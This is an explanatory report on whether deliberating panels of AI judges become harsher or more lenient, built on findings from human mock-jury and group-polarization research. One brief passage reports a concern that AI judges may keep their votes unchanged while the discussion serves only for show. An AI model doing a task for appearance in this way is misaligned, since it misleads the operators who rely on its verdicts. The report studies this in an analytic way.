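# Can we predict which way committees of AI judges will drift after deliberating?

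## What is a committee of AI judges, and what counts as drift?

An AI judge is a language model (a program that produces text in response to written instructions) used to assess content. It may mark an essay, pick the better of two answers, or decide whether a message is unsafe. A committee is a group of AI judges with a rule for combining their separate verdicts into one. In some committees, the judges receive no information about each other, while in others they deliberate, which means each judge receives the others' verdicts or reasons and may then revise its own.

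Psychologists have known for decades that discussion can leave juries and other small groups harsher or more lenient than their members were at the start. The same can happen to a panel of AI judges. We need to define drift before we can predict its direction, because the same panel on the same case can count as having become harsher, more lenient or neither, depending on the point of comparison.

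### What an AI judge does

Most AI judges give one of three kinds of verdict. A score rates one piece of content on a scale, with or without a reference answer for comparison. A pairwise choice picks the better of two pieces. A label puts content into a category, such as safe or unsafe. The format can change the result even when the model and the content stay the same. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026), GPT-5 scored answers from 0 to 100 and often gave two answers the same score. In 3,662 of these ties, one answer was better by the reference standard. When asked to compare the two directly, GPT-5 picked one 97.9% of the time, with an accuracy of 78.5%.

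*ROPOLL* (Acharya, Pan and Verkhovsky, 2026) defines a judge as a model together with a rubric, which sets out the marking criteria, and a parser, the software that extracts a score from the model's text. Changing the rubric or the parser can therefore change the verdicts even if the model stays the same.

Judges also differ in how severe they are before any discussion. In *Privacy Washing* (2026), three judges checked pairs of statements from privacy policies for contradictions. On one dataset, the Google judge flagged 6.5% of the pairs, the Anthropic judge 13.0% and the OpenAI judge 16.4%. The panel initially confirmed 33 contradictions in that dataset, 16 of them by 2–1 votes with the Google judge dissenting. A different trio might have reported a rather different number of contradictions in the same policies.

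Educational testing has a way to put a number on severity, many-facet Rasch measurement, and *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) applies it to human and AI raters of summaries. The model describes the odds that rater *r* gives summary *i* the mark *c* + 1 and not the mark *c*, on quality dimension *d*:

$$\log \frac{P(c+1)}{P(c)} = \theta_i - \rho_r - \delta_d - \tau_c$$

Here θ is the quality of the summary, ρ the severity of the rater, δ the difficulty of scoring well on that dimension, and τ the difficulty of the step from one mark to the next. If one rater's ρ is 1 higher than another's, that rater's odds of giving the same summary the higher of two adjacent marks are about 63% lower. The formula separates the rater's severity from the summary's quality, which a raw average cannot do.

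### Three ways to run a panel

The simplest panel collects independent votes. In *Replacing Judges with Juries*, Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues (2024) proposed it as a substitute for the single large judge that most evaluations then used. They pooled three small models from different developers (Command R, Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-3.5, all since superseded) and compared the panel with GPT-4. On one set of factual questions, the panel's agreement with human graders was 0.763 on Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and equals 1 when agreement is perfect. GPT-4 scored 0.627 and cost more than seven times as much. Telling GPT-4 not to overthink raised its score to 0.725, so some of the gap came from the wording of the instructions.

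Independent voting is still common in 2026. In *GPBam* (2026), a benchmark of German public-law exams, three models from different developers grade each essay separately, and the benchmark uses the median grade because the judges may differ in severity. *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026) needed more than 10,000 assessments, too many for its medical experts, so three models scored the diagnoses without seeing one another's scores, and the researchers averaged the results. *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026), which tests a safety patch for language models, bases its headline results on a majority vote of three judges. Those judges were unanimous on only about 22% of some 280,000 responses, leaving many disagreements they could have discussed.

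Other committees discuss a case before they vote. In *Unanimity Without Persuasion*, Shu (2026) had seven judges from seven providers decide separately whether pieces of code were correct. Each judge then saw the other six verdicts, with up to 400 characters of reasoning for each, and decided again. A majority vote settled the outcome. The survey *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026) gives the usual argument for discussion, which is that judges who debate can catch biases that a single model would carry into its verdict.

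A panel can also discuss until its judges agree on one verdict. This differs from a unanimity rule, which is a way of counting votes and needs no discussion. In *Vibe Coding on Trial* (2026), for example, a committee accepts a database query only when every judge accepts it. The rule makes the committee harsh, because one objection is enough to reject a query.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) compared all three designs in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. Their judges read a debate between two AI debaters over which of two statements was true. The researchers had planted a true or false background belief in each judge's instructions, so we would expect accuracy near 50%. With three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, accuracy was 53.8% after independent voting, 50.0% after discussion without a required consensus, and 44.0% after discussion with a forced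 consensus, which was significantly lower than the other two. These figures aren't strictly comparable, because those for voting and forced consensus are based on group decisions, while the one for open discussion is based on judges' individual final answers.

Some systems use courtroom roles but are not panels in this sense. In *Efficient LLM Safety Evaluation through Multi-Agent Debate* (2025), a critic argues that a response is unsafe, a defender answers, and a separate judge decides. Only the judge's verdict counts, and the critic and defender are instructed which side to argue. *JudgePanel* (Qian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trains one compact judge on records of stronger judges' discussions. If those discussions leaned in one direction, the compact judge could plausibly learn to lean the same way without deliberating itself.

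### Drift depends on the baseline

A panel drifts when its verdicts after deliberation differ from a stated baseline without deliberation, and the difference persists in one direction across many cases. A panel that is harsher on one essay and more lenient on the next has not drifted, even though its verdicts have changed.

Whether a committee has drifted, and in which direction, can depend on the baseline. Suppose five judges mark an essay out of 100, with a pass mark of 50. Alone, they give it 20, 45, 60, 65 and 70. After a discussion, they agree on 56. That is higher than their original mean of 52 but lower than their original median of 60, and the essay still passes, as it would have by majority vote before the discussion.

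| Baseline, from the solo verdicts | Value | Deliberated verdict (56, a pass) |
|---|---|---|
| Average judge | 52 | more lenient by 4 points |
| Median judge | 60 | harsher by 4 points |
| Majority vote | pass, 3 to 2 | no change |

All three rows are correct. The one very low mark lowers the average but doesn't change the median, and the majority vote counts only whether each mark is above or below 50. If the same pattern held across a thousand essays, one analyst could report lenient drift, another harsh drift and a third no drift, depending on which measure they used.

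Real panels produce the same puzzle. In *Social Pressure Breaks Majority Voting in LLM Safety Panels*, Hu and Qu (2026) had six open-weight models, each with 7 to 32 billion parameters, label content as safe or unsafe. Working alone, the average judge flagged 36.4% of harmless items as unsafe, while a majority vote over the same verdicts flagged 21.6%. Hu and Qu then asked again, adding a message in which six simulated peers abstained. This time the average judge flagged 56.5% and the majority vote flagged 43.0%. The second majority vote was 21.4 points harsher than the first and 6.6 points harsher than the average solo judge, but 13.5 points more lenient than the average judge on the second asking. Deliberation caused none of these differences, because no judge had seen another's verdict or heard an argument.

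Which baseline to use depends on the decision. An operator choosing between a panel that votes immediately and one that deliberates first should compare the deliberated verdict with the combined solo verdicts, because the panel would have delivered those without deliberation. A researcher who wants to know whether judges changed their minds should compare the average judge's verdict before and after deliberation. Attributing the change to the other judges also requires a re-ask control, in which each judge answers again without learning any other judge's verdict. All of these comparisons require the operator to keep the solo verdicts. *12 Angry AI Agents* (2026) also recommends checking final votes against first-pass votes, but out of concern that the judges never change their votes and the discussion is only for show.

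### Which way is harsh?

In this report, "harsher" means towards convicting, failing, flagging or a lower score, and "more lenient" means towards acquitting, passing, clearing or a higher score. Both terms describe how a judgement treats the person whose work or conduct is being judged. In content moderation, a false alarm is therefore harsh on whoever wrote a harmless post, and a miss is lenient to whoever wrote a harmful one, even if it harms readers. *External Experience Serving in Production LLM Systems* (2026) notes that in a live moderation system, false alarms penalise legitimate expression and misses let unsafe content through.

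An analyst should decide which direction counts as harsher before looking at any results. Otherwise the same movement can be called "more careful" in one write-up and "more severe" in another, and the analyst may be tempted to choose the label that flatters the panel. The scales are also easy to misread. Hu and Qu also asked their judges to rate each item's harmfulness from 0 to 10, where a higher number is harsher, whereas a higher mark on an essay is more lenient. Some tasks have no harsher answer. Carro and colleagues asked which of two statements was true, so their experiment measures accuracy and cannot show drift in this sense.

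A lean can also be deliberate. *What is the AILuminate benchmark?*, from MLCommons, describes a chatbot safety test in which an ensemble of models grades the responses. MLCommons adapted the ensemble to minimise false "non-violating" judgements while still limiting false "violating" ones, accepting some extra harshness in return for fewer missed violations. That harshness belongs in the baseline, and drift is any further shift that deliberation would produce.

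### Drift is not the same as error

Drift is measured against the judgments of the panel's own members, while error is measured against the right answer or the best available stand-in, such as labels from human experts. In the invented case, the median judge gave 60 and the discussion ended at 56. The panel's marks alone can't show whether the discussion reduced the error. If experienced examiners would have given 50, it removed part of a shared mistake, but if they would have given 70, it made the mistake worse.

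AI judges can also be wrong without drifting. The medical jury in *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* never deliberated, yet it was consistently stricter than the human panels. Song, Kim and colleagues (2026) found a milder case in *Beyond Consensus*, where six small or older models marked Korean essays from 1 to 5. A single judge with neutral instructions gave an average mark of 3.35, while human markers averaged 3.49. A lenient drift of 0.14 would have made the averages match, but the marks on individual essays could still have been wrong.

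Agreement among AI judges is not a reliable substitute for reference labels, because the judges' mistakes are not independent. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) nevertheless treats a unanimous verdict from three judges as high-confidence. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, estimate that ten judges supplied about as much information as 3.5 independent ones, and Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, estimate that a panel of 32 had roughly two effective votes. Unanimity is even weaker evidence after discussion. On the pieces of code that Shu could follow through every round, one round of discussion raised the share of unanimous verdicts from 39.5% to 95.2%, while the accuracy of the majority vote rose only from 91.8% to 92.4%, a gain of two cases out of 291. Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of trusted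 examples to find the mistakes that judges share, and the same set would show whether a drift had made the verdicts more or less accurate.

### What can look like persuasion

When a panel's verdicts differ from those of its members, the cause is often something other than persuasion. Voting alone can create a difference. In the invented case, two of the five judges failed the essay, but a majority vote passes it, so the panel looks more lenient than its average member before any discussion. Asking the judges a second time can also change the verdicts. When Shu told judges to take another careful look, without telling them what the others thought, unanimity rose by 79.6% as much as it did after a full round of discussion.

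Designers often assign roles to judges in the hope of a livelier debate, but role instructions can also change scores on their own. When Song and colleagues told a judge to be strict, its average score on the Korean essays fell from 3.35 to 2.73, with no other judge involved. Anyone who compares a panel containing such a judge with a neutral solo judge will count the effect of the instruction as an effect of the discussion. Giving each judge the same role in the baseline as in the panel avoids this error.

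Finally, the fault may come from misreading the model's output. Acharya and colleagues point out that a parser may turn a refusal or a garbled reply into a fixed score such as 0, and on one dataset their smallest judge produced unreadable output 33% of the time. If the parser had misread the harshest judge's 20 as a 0 in the invented case, the average would have dropped from 52 to 48, below the pass mark, but the median would have stayed at 60.

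## When does deliberation make human juries more lenient?

Criminal juries are the most closely studied panels. Jurors hear the same evidence, form their own opinions, deliberate, and return one verdict, and psychologists have often compared the opinions with the verdicts. *Jury Decision Making* (Devine, Clayton and colleagues, 2001) reviewed 206 studies of deliberating juries published between 1955 and 1999. About two-thirds used mock juries, in which volunteers read or listen to a simulated trial and then deliberate. The rest studied real juries, mostly through court records and interviews with former jurors.

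A jury usually reaches the verdict that most of its members favoured at the start. In the 1950s Harry Kalven and Hans Zeisel interviewed jurors from 225 real trials and reconstructed the first ballot in each. The verdict that the majority favoured on that ballot was the jury's final verdict more than 90% of the time. But the size of the majority isn't all that matters. In mock juries, eight jurors for conviction win less often than eight for acquittal, so deliberation tends to favour acquittal.

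### The leniency asymmetry

In 1988 the psychologists Robert MacCoun and Norbert Kerr reviewed the early mock-jury experiments and pooled their results in a meta-analysis. Their 2012 paper, *Is the Leniency Asymmetry Really Dead?*, summarises the finding, which they call the leniency asymmetry. A faction favouring acquittal tends to have a better chance of prevailing than an equally large faction favouring conviction. The asymmetry can hold even in a jury that convicts, if the faction for conviction was large enough to overcome it.

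The asymmetry favouring acquittal is easiest to see in juries that start evenly split. *Explaining Jury Verdicts* (Devine, Olafson and colleagues, 2004) reports that laboratory juries usually adopt the verdict of an initial majority of two-thirds or more, while those without such a majority generally acquit or hang (fail to agree). Some asymmetry remains even when one side has a large majority. In one of the experiments summarised in the 2001 review, two-thirds majorities for acquittal prevailed much more often than two-thirds majorities for conviction.

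An experiment from MacCoun's doctoral research illustrates this. In *Modeling the Impact of Extralegal Bias and Defined Standards of Proof* (1984), MacCoun analysed the verdicts of 321 psychology students on a fictional car theft. The police had found the defendant's fingerprints in the stolen car and cheques made out to him in the garage where it was being repainted. The defendant said that he worked at the garage, that he had left the prints while painting, and that the cheques were his wages. MacCoun had adjusted the evidence in small pilot studies to make the case close, and 52.6% of the students favoured conviction before discussing it.

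Most of the students then deliberated in groups of two to four, with about half an hour to reach a unanimous verdict. The results from the 59 four-person juries show how deliberation ended for each initial split.

| Solo verdicts (guilty–not guilty) | Juries | Convicted | Acquitted | Hung |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4–0 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 3–1 | 26 | 10 | 4 | 12 |
| 2–2 | 14 | 3 | 7 | 4 |
| 1–3 | 12 | 2 | 8 | 2 |
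| 0–4 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 |

Deliberation left these juries clearly more lenient than a majority vote without discussion would have. In such a vote, 29 would have convicted, 16 would have acquitted and 14 would have tied. After deliberation, 18 convicted, 23 acquitted and 18 hung. Individual students also became more lenient on average. On a 22-point scale combining each student's verdict with their confidence in it, the average fell from 12.23, just on the guilty side of the midpoint, to 10.66, just on the not-guilty side.

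The evidence for the asymmetry itself is weaker. Seven evenly split juries acquitted and three convicted, but ten tosses of a fair coin give a result at least that uneven about a third of the time. Among the juries that reached a verdict, three-person majorities won 8 times out of 10 when they favoured acquittal and 10 times out of 14 when they favoured conviction. The dissertation reports a significant chi-square of 6.17 for this comparison, but recalculating from the counts shows that the statistic tests whether the initial majority predicts the verdict at all. The difference between the two success rates is well within chance. A single experiment of this size can't establish the asymmetry, which is why the pooled result of 1988 is stronger evidence.

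A lone juror for acquittal won over the other three in only 4 of 26 juries, about the same rate as a lone juror for conviction (2 of 12). But the lone acquitter deadlocked another 12 juries, while the lone convicter deadlocked only 2. Much of the acquitters' advantage therefore came from blocking convictions rather than winning acquittals. Whether that counts as leniency depends on what happens after a deadlock. A hung jury usually helps the defendant, but another kind of panel might settle the matter by a vote, which the lone dissenter would lose.

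These deadlocks may also be partly an artefact of the experiment. Four-person juries hung 30.5% of the time, compared with about 5% in Kalven and Zeisel's survey of real juries. Some groups told the experimenters that they had "hung a long time ago" and had been waiting for the session to end. Others may have run out of time.

### Why acquittal may be easier to argue for

The usual explanation starts with the jury's instructions. Criminal courts tell jurors to presume innocence and to convict only if the prosecution proves guilt beyond reasonable doubt, so acquittal is the default. Most civil cases use a weaker standard, the preponderance of the evidence, under which the side with the greater weight of evidence wins.

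Decision theory gives a way to express the two standards as numbers. Let $C_I$ be the cost of convicting an innocent person and $C_G$ the cost of acquitting a guilty one. If correct verdicts cost nothing, a juror who wants to keep the expected cost down should convict only when the probability of guilt is above

$$p^* = \frac{C_I}{C_I + C_G}$$

The eighteenth-century jurist William Blackstone held that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. Taken literally, this makes $C_I$ ten times $C_G$ and puts the threshold at 10/11, or about 0.91. If the two mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is 0.5, which corresponds to the preponderance of the evidence standard.

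A high threshold for conviction already makes jurors more lenient in their solo verdicts, so it does not produce drift on its own. Deliberation adds further leniency only if the threshold also makes arguments for acquittal more effective than arguments for conviction.

Suppose two jurors in the car-theft case share a conviction threshold of 0.9. The first puts the probability of guilt at 0.94 and votes to convict, while the second puts it at 0.70 and votes to acquit. The second juror points out that a man who repaints cars will leave fingerprints on them. If this lowers the first juror's estimate by only 0.05, to 0.89, that juror must switch to acquittal. To change the second juror's vote, the first would have to raise the second's estimate by more than 0.20. Answering the point about the fingerprints might not be enough, because the second juror may also have doubts about the wages or the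 alibi, and a single remaining doubt can keep the estimate below 0.9.

With a threshold of 0.5, this advantage can disappear. A juror at 0.65 and another at 0.35 are equally far from changing their votes, so equally strong arguments can sway them equally easily. If this explanation is right, the asymmetry should be strong when jurors must be sure beyond reasonable doubt, and weak or absent when they need only decide which side has the better evidence.

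The wording of the instructions could add to the effect. MacCoun's students in the stricter condition heard that a reasonable doubt is "a doubt for which you can give a reason". A juror told this knows what to contribute to the discussion, and other jurors can take up a doubt that comes with a reason. The instructions contain no comparable guidance for a juror who finds the evidence as a whole convincing.

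### Does the standard of proof cause the asymmetry?

MacCoun designed his 1984 experiment partly to test this prediction. Some students received the reasonable-doubt instructions, and others received preponderance instructions adapted from a civil case. The instructions clearly affected the students' solo verdicts, with 44.6% favouring conviction under reasonable doubt and 59.5% under preponderance.

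The standard of proof had a much less clear effect on deliberation. Of the nine evenly split juries under reasonable doubt, five acquitted, one convicted and three hung. Of the five under preponderance, two acquitted, two convicted and one hung. This fits the prediction, but only ten of these juries reached a verdict, and the difference could easily have arisen by chance. Juries that started 3–1 for conviction showed the opposite pattern. Under reasonable doubt, where the majority should have struggled most, three convicted, none acquitted and four hung. Under preponderance, seven convicted, four acquitted and eight hung. Across all the splits, MacCoun found no significant evidence that the standard of proof changed the asymmetry.

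The test was weak, as MacCoun acknowledged. Dividing 59 juries among five initial splits, three outcomes and two sets of instructions leaves very few in each group. Using four-person juries is another drawback, because a minority can only be one person, and the difficulty of disagreeing alone may outweigh any help from the standard of proof.

The preponderance condition lowered the amount of proof required for a conviction, but jurors were still instructed to presume the defendant innocent until the prosecution had established guilt, so acquittal remained the default. If the presumption of innocence contributes to the asymmetry independently of the threshold, we would expect some leniency to survive in both conditions. The overall figures are compatible with that, since both sets of juries ended up more lenient than their members had been. Under reasonable doubt, 44% of the members of four-person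 juries favoured conviction before deliberating, and 29% of the juries that reached a verdict convicted. Under preponderance, the figures were 64% and 54%.

MacCoun suggested a more powerful design, in which the researcher deliberately forms evenly split juries. In their 1988 paper, he and Kerr reported another experiment comparing the two standards. This time, as predicted, the asymmetry appeared under reasonable doubt but not under preponderance of the evidence. This is the most direct support for the explanation, although it must be weighed against the null result from four years earlier.

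An older experiment points the same way. Kerr, Atkin and colleagues (1976) gave mock jurors a strict definition of reasonable doubt, a lax one or none at all. As MacCoun reports their results, the share of guilty verdicts fell from 46% before deliberation to 35% after it under the strict definition. It rose slightly in the other two groups, from 60% to 62% under the lax definition and from 51% to 57% with no definition. However, the three groups also started with different shares of guilty verdicts, and discussion may have strengthened whichever view was more common in each. This tendency, called group polarization, would explain much of the pattern without reference to the burden of proof.

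It is also unclear how far jurors use the standards of proof as the theory supposes. Eisenberg, Hannaford-Agor and colleagues (2004), in *Judge-Jury Agreement in Criminal Cases*, cite a survey by Rita Simon and Linda Mahan in which 106 trial judges and 25 jurors expressed both standards as probabilities. The judges put reasonable doubt at 89% and preponderance at 61%, while the jurors gave almost the same figure for both, 79% and 77%.

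MacCoun found something similar when he asked his students for the lowest probability of guilt at which they would convict. On one scale, the average was 0.67 under reasonable doubt and 0.68 under preponderance. A less direct estimate, based on how good or bad they considered each possible trial outcome, gave thresholds of 0.56 and 0.52. The instructions did have some effect, since they convicted less often under the stricter standard. But the students do not seem to have adopted a threshold anywhere near 0.9. The arithmetic of the two jurors above is therefore better read as explaining why the argument is lopsided than as describing what jurors calculate.

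### The dispute over real juries

Mock juries let researchers record every juror's solo verdict and present the same case many times. But the jurors are volunteers, often students, and their verdicts have no legal effect. Several studies of real juries therefore posed a serious challenge when they failed to find the leniency asymmetry. Some found no difference between the two sides, and others found a severity asymmetry, in which factions for conviction did better than equally large factions for acquittal.

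Comparisons between juries and trial judges don't show whether deliberation makes juries more lenient, because they compare the verdict with the judge's opinion rather than with the jurors' own opinions before deliberation. Kalven and Zeisel asked trial judges how they would have decided some 3,500 cases. Judge and jury agreed in 78% of them, the jury was more lenient in 19% and it was harsher in 3%. Eisenberg and colleagues found a similar imbalance in more than 300 felony trials in Los Angeles, Phoenix, the Bronx and Washington, D.C. But the jurors may already have been more lenient than the judge before they deliberated, in which case deliberation need not have changed anything. Eisenberg and colleagues attribute most of the gap to the trial judges' lower threshold for conviction, which is a difference between judges and jurors rather than an effect of deliberation.

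Studies of what happens in the jury room usually have to rely on jurors' memories of the first ballot, and jurors may have talked for some time before taking it. If a few of them moved towards acquittal during that conversation, a study that uses the first ballot as its baseline will miss that part of the drift.

Kerr and MacCoun raised a different objection in 2012, that the way field researchers had coded their data might be biased and would tend to understate any leniency asymmetry. When they corrected for this bias in the data from three field studies, they did find a leniency asymmetry, though a weaker one than in mock juries.

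They attribute the remaining gap to the strength of the evidence. Experimenters choose close cases, as MacCoun did, because a case that everyone decides the same way reveals nothing about deliberation. In a typical real trial the evidence favours one side more heavily. When the evidence against the defendant is strong, jurors who want to convict can answer most of the doubts that the others raise, so the default gives those others less of an advantage. So a 6–6 split in such a case is not really comparable to a 6–6 split in a laboratory case.

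This explanation is reasonable, and the study by Eisenberg and colleagues gives it some indirect support. When the evidence was of middling strength, trial judges were more inclined than juries to convict, whether judges or jurors rated the evidence. When the judges considered the prosecution's case weak, they acquitted more often than the juries did. So juries were more lenient only in some cases. As explained above, though, the study compares juries with trial judges, so it cannot confirm an effect of deliberation.

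Another of Kerr and MacCoun's arguments is less convincing as evidence because it assumes that the reasonable-doubt standard causes the leniency asymmetry, and experiments disagree on whether it does. They note that if real juries showed no asymmetry, this would raise important questions about whether jurors follow the standard. But jurors could faithfully apply a strict standard in their solo verdicts and then discuss the case without either side having an advantage.

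The reanalysis brings the field evidence closer to the laboratory evidence, though the two still differ. The researchers who first established the effect made the correction, which covered three studies. This suggests that real juries probably lean the same way as mock juries, but by a smaller and still uncertain amount.

### The same default, but not for every defendant

A default of acquittal is not enough to produce lenient drift, since juries in equally close cases don't all drift that way. In *Emergence of Extralegal Bias During Jury Deliberation* (MacCoun, 1990), mock juries shifted towards acquittal when the defendant was physically attractive but not when he was unattractive, even though his looks had made no difference to the jurors' judgments before they deliberated.

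The 1984 dissertation describes an experiment with the same pattern of results, and the two should not be counted as independent confirmations. Each trial transcript included a photograph of either an attractive or an unattractive male defendant. MacCoun also varied the victim's photograph and the standard of proof, independently of the defendant's looks. Before deliberation, students' average ratings on the 22-point guilt scale were 12.19 for the attractive defendant and 12.28 for the unattractive one. After deliberation, the averages were 9.47 and 11.82. Of the 43 groups that saw an attractive defendant, 26 acquitted, 9 convicted and 8 hung. Of the 44 that saw an unattractive one, 15 acquitted, 17 convicted and 12 hung.

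Verdicts for attractive and unattractive defendants differed most among juries that began evenly split. All four that judged an attractive defendant acquitted him. Of the ten that judged an unattractive defendant, three acquitted, three convicted and four hung, so they showed no sign of the asymmetry. These numbers are tiny, and MacCoun found no significant evidence that the defendant's appearance changed how initial splits turned into verdicts. He suggested that jurors might use appearance as a tie-breaker once they are deadlocked on the evidence.

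In 1984 MacCoun leaned towards explaining this result as special treatment for the attractive defendant. By 1990 he was emphasising that juries usually shift towards acquittal in close criminal cases. On that reading, the unattractive defendant was the exception, because he was denied the benefit of the doubt that defendants normally get. The second explanation fits better with other mock-jury studies, but the experiment can't show which is right because it had no condition without photographs.

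An earlier study suggests that details other than appearance can have this effect. As MacCoun recounts, Valerie Hans and Anthony Doob (1976) told some mock jurors that a man accused of burglary had a previous conviction for the same crime. Before deliberation, 45% of these jurors favoured conviction, compared with 40% of those who knew of no record. Afterwards, 40% of the juries that knew about the record convicted, but none of the others did. As with appearance, the individual verdicts were nearly the same, but deliberation made juries much more lenient only when they knew of no record. Hans and Doob counted 71 remarks about the record in the deliberations, and only 14 urged the jury not to hold it against the defendant.

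In both experiments, the jurors' solo verdicts were almost no help in predicting how they would drift after deliberating. Someone who knew only those verdicts and the instructions would have made the same forecast for both defendants and been wrong about one of them.

### What a forecaster can use

How much deliberation raises a panel's overall acquittal rate depends partly on how many of its cases are close. Suppose that 10 cases in every 100 begin with an even split and that the panel decides the other 90 as its initial majority would. Without an asymmetry, the even splits should produce about five acquittals and five convictions. If they produce seven acquittals and three convictions instead, as in MacCoun's experiment when hung juries are excluded, the acquittal rate rises from 50% to 70% in the close cases. The overall rate rises by only two percentage points, which might go unnoticed.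 This could explain why the effect is weaker in real trials than in the laboratory.

The default of acquittal is a less certain guide. It is a plausible reason to expect leniency from a criminal jury, and the experiments of 1976 and 1988 support it, but the 1984 experiment did not find the predicted effect, and the unattractive defendant gained little from the default even though it applied to him too. It is also risky to apply the argument to a panel with the opposite default, such as one told to flag content whenever there is doubt. By the same reasoning, deliberation should make that panel harsher, since one unanswered worry would justify a flag, but MacCoun's comparison didn't test whether reversing the default would reverse the drift. It changed only how much proof a conviction required, and acquittal remained the verdict when the proof fell short.

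## When does discussion make human groups harsher or more extreme?

Mock criminal juries tend to drift towards acquittal, but discussion can also make groups harsher. Mock civil juries have ordered heavier payments than their typical member wanted, and grant reviewers have marked applications down after meeting to discuss them. In other experiments, discussion made some groups harsher and others more lenient, depending on their members' initial opinions.

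### Group polarization

In 1961 James Stoner, a master's student at MIT, found that groups gave riskier advice than their members had given alone. This surprised psychologists, who expected groups to settle near the average of their members' opinions. In one standard problem, an engineer with a secure job could join a new company that might fail. Each person writes down the lowest chance of success at which the engineer should move, from 1 in 10 to 9 in 10, and then discusses the question with others.

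Later experiments also produced shifts towards caution. Discussion strengthened whichever preference people began with, whether for risk or for caution. Serge Moscovici and Marisa Zavalloni used the term group polarization for the general tendency of group members to move further in the direction they already leaned. The members move together towards one end of the scale, rather than splitting into two camps as the name might suggest.

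The direction in which polarization shifts a panel's average therefore depends on the cases it judges. Suppose examiners mark 100 essays, and discussion pushes every mark 7 points further from the pass mark of 50. If 50 essays started above the pass mark and 50 below, the average stays the same, although the panel has become more extreme about every essay. If 30 started above and 70 below, the average falls by 2.8 points. The same panel could look harsh one year and generous the next because the candidates had changed.

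We need to know the solo verdicts to forecast polarization. The leniency asymmetry in criminal juries, however, favours acquittal whichever way the jurors lean, so to forecast an asymmetry like this we need to know which verdict is the default.

### Why groups become more extreme

According to persuasive arguments theory, people change their opinions because they hear reasons they hadn't thought of. Suppose each of six jurors has noticed two reasons to punish a defendant and one reason not to. If their reasons for punishment all differ but their reason against it is the same, after the discussion everyone knows twelve reasons for punishment and only one against. If all six had noticed the same two reasons for punishment, they would learn nothing from the discussion, and on this theory their opinions should stay the same. That may matter for a panel of copies of one language model, which will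 probably notice much the same things.

Social comparison theory assumes that people want to be well regarded. Jurors who think of themselves as tough on corporate wrongdoing may discover that everyone else in the room is just as tough, and take a harsher position to stay ahead of them. This can happen without anyone offering an argument, because jurors only need to learn where the others stand.

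In a 1986 meta-analysis of experiments on both theories, Daniel Isenberg found good evidence for each, though persuasive arguments tended to have the larger effect. Each process also seemed able to work without the other.

The theories make opposite predictions about groups that begin divided. If people on each side compare themselves mainly with their allies, both sides should become more extreme and the gap should grow. If arguments cause the shift, the gap should shrink, because each side hears reasons it had missed. *Depolarization of attitudes in groups* reports two experiments with 455 undergraduates in which the gap shrank dramatically. The usual polarization appeared too, but it was small by comparison. The gap also shrank more on less popular topics, where the students had presumably heard fewer of the arguments before.

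So we should expect polarization mainly when most members of a panel already lean the same way. An evenly split panel is more likely to converge, and polarization gives no reason to expect either the harsher or the more lenient side to prevail.

People may also talk themselves into more extreme views. Brauer, Judd and Gliner (1995) separately varied how often group members spoke about an issue and how often they heard others speak about it. Expressing a view repeatedly made people's attitudes more extreme, especially in groups whose members repeated each other's arguments. Some of the change that looks like persuasion by others may therefore come from speakers repeating their own views. In a panel of AI judges, a re-ask control could detect part of this effect if each judge had to restate its reasons as well as its verdict.

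### One set of juries, three patterns

Punitive damages are money that a civil court orders a defendant to pay as punishment, on top of any compensation for the victim. Sunstein, Kahneman and Schkade (2000), in *Deliberating about Dollars*, tested how deliberation changes these awards. They recruited 3,048 people eligible for jury service and formed 509 mock juries, normally of six people, to consider 15 cases. The jurors recorded their own judgments before deliberating, so the researchers could compare each jury's verdict with its members' earlier judgments.

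The effect of deliberation depended on the question. When juries decided whether to punish the defendant at all, neither side had an advantage. When they rated how severe the punishment should be, from 0 to 8, they polarized, with high ratings rising and low ratings falling. But when they chose a sum of money, they became harsher, which Sunstein and colleagues call a severity shift. Of the awards above zero, 83% were higher than the amount the jury's median juror had chosen alone.

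Discussion could therefore shift a jury's two judgments of the same defendant in opposite directions. If jurors thought the conduct only mildly bad, discussion would tend to lower their rating of the punishment it deserved but raise the amount they ordered the defendant to pay, so a forecast based on the ratings would tend to get the direction of the change in payment wrong.

To compare shifts on such different scales, the researchers used a measure based on rank, which they call deliberation shift. Take the six jurors' solo judgments and the jury's verdict, and put all seven in order from lowest to highest. If the verdict comes fourth, three jurors wanted less and three wanted more, so there has been no shift. If *r* is the verdict's place in the order, then

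$$\text{deliberation shift} = \frac{r-4}{3}$$

The score runs from −1, when the verdict is lower than every solo judgment, to +1, when it is higher than all of them. A verdict in fifth place has moved one of three possible steps, so it scores +1/3.

Suppose six jurors would have awarded $0, $50,000, $100,000, $200,000, $500,000 and $5 million, and they agree on $300,000 after deliberating. The verdict ranks fifth from the bottom and scores 1/3. An award of $499,000 would have scored the same, because only the order counts. This prevents a few enormous awards from dominating the average score, but the score doesn't measure how much more the defendant has to pay.

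### Are arguments for higher awards more persuasive?

Sunstein and colleagues explain the severity shift by what they call a "rhetorical asymmetry", meaning that jurors who ask for more money have the easier case to make. This may be because a juror who wants a larger award can point out that a rich company would hardly notice a small one, whereas a juror who wants a smaller award may agree that the company deserves punishment and then has to explain why $200,000 is enough when $500,000 isn't obviously too much.

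If arguments for punishment were more persuasive in general, though, we would expect to see their effect on the other questions too. On those questions, jurors who wanted to punish the defendant had no advantage, and low ratings fell further. Any rhetorical advantage must therefore be limited to questions about money, or at least be much stronger on them.

The dollar scale is another possible explanation. An award can't go below zero but has no upper limit, so one juror can be much further above the others than anyone can be below them. In the invented jury, the median of the solo awards is $150,000, but the $5 million award pulls the mean up to $975,000. The verdict of $300,000 is twice the median and less than a third of the mean. The jurors could have reached it by compromising and moving a little towards their most severe member, without anyone having made a better argument. On a scale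 from 0 to 8, no juror can be so far from the rest, and a compromise will usually stay closer to the median.

This explanation accounts for the contrast between ratings and dollars more simply than a rhetorical advantage does. But it is incomplete, because mock juries have sometimes awarded more than any of their members favoured beforehand, and a compromise can't exceed the highest figure proposed.

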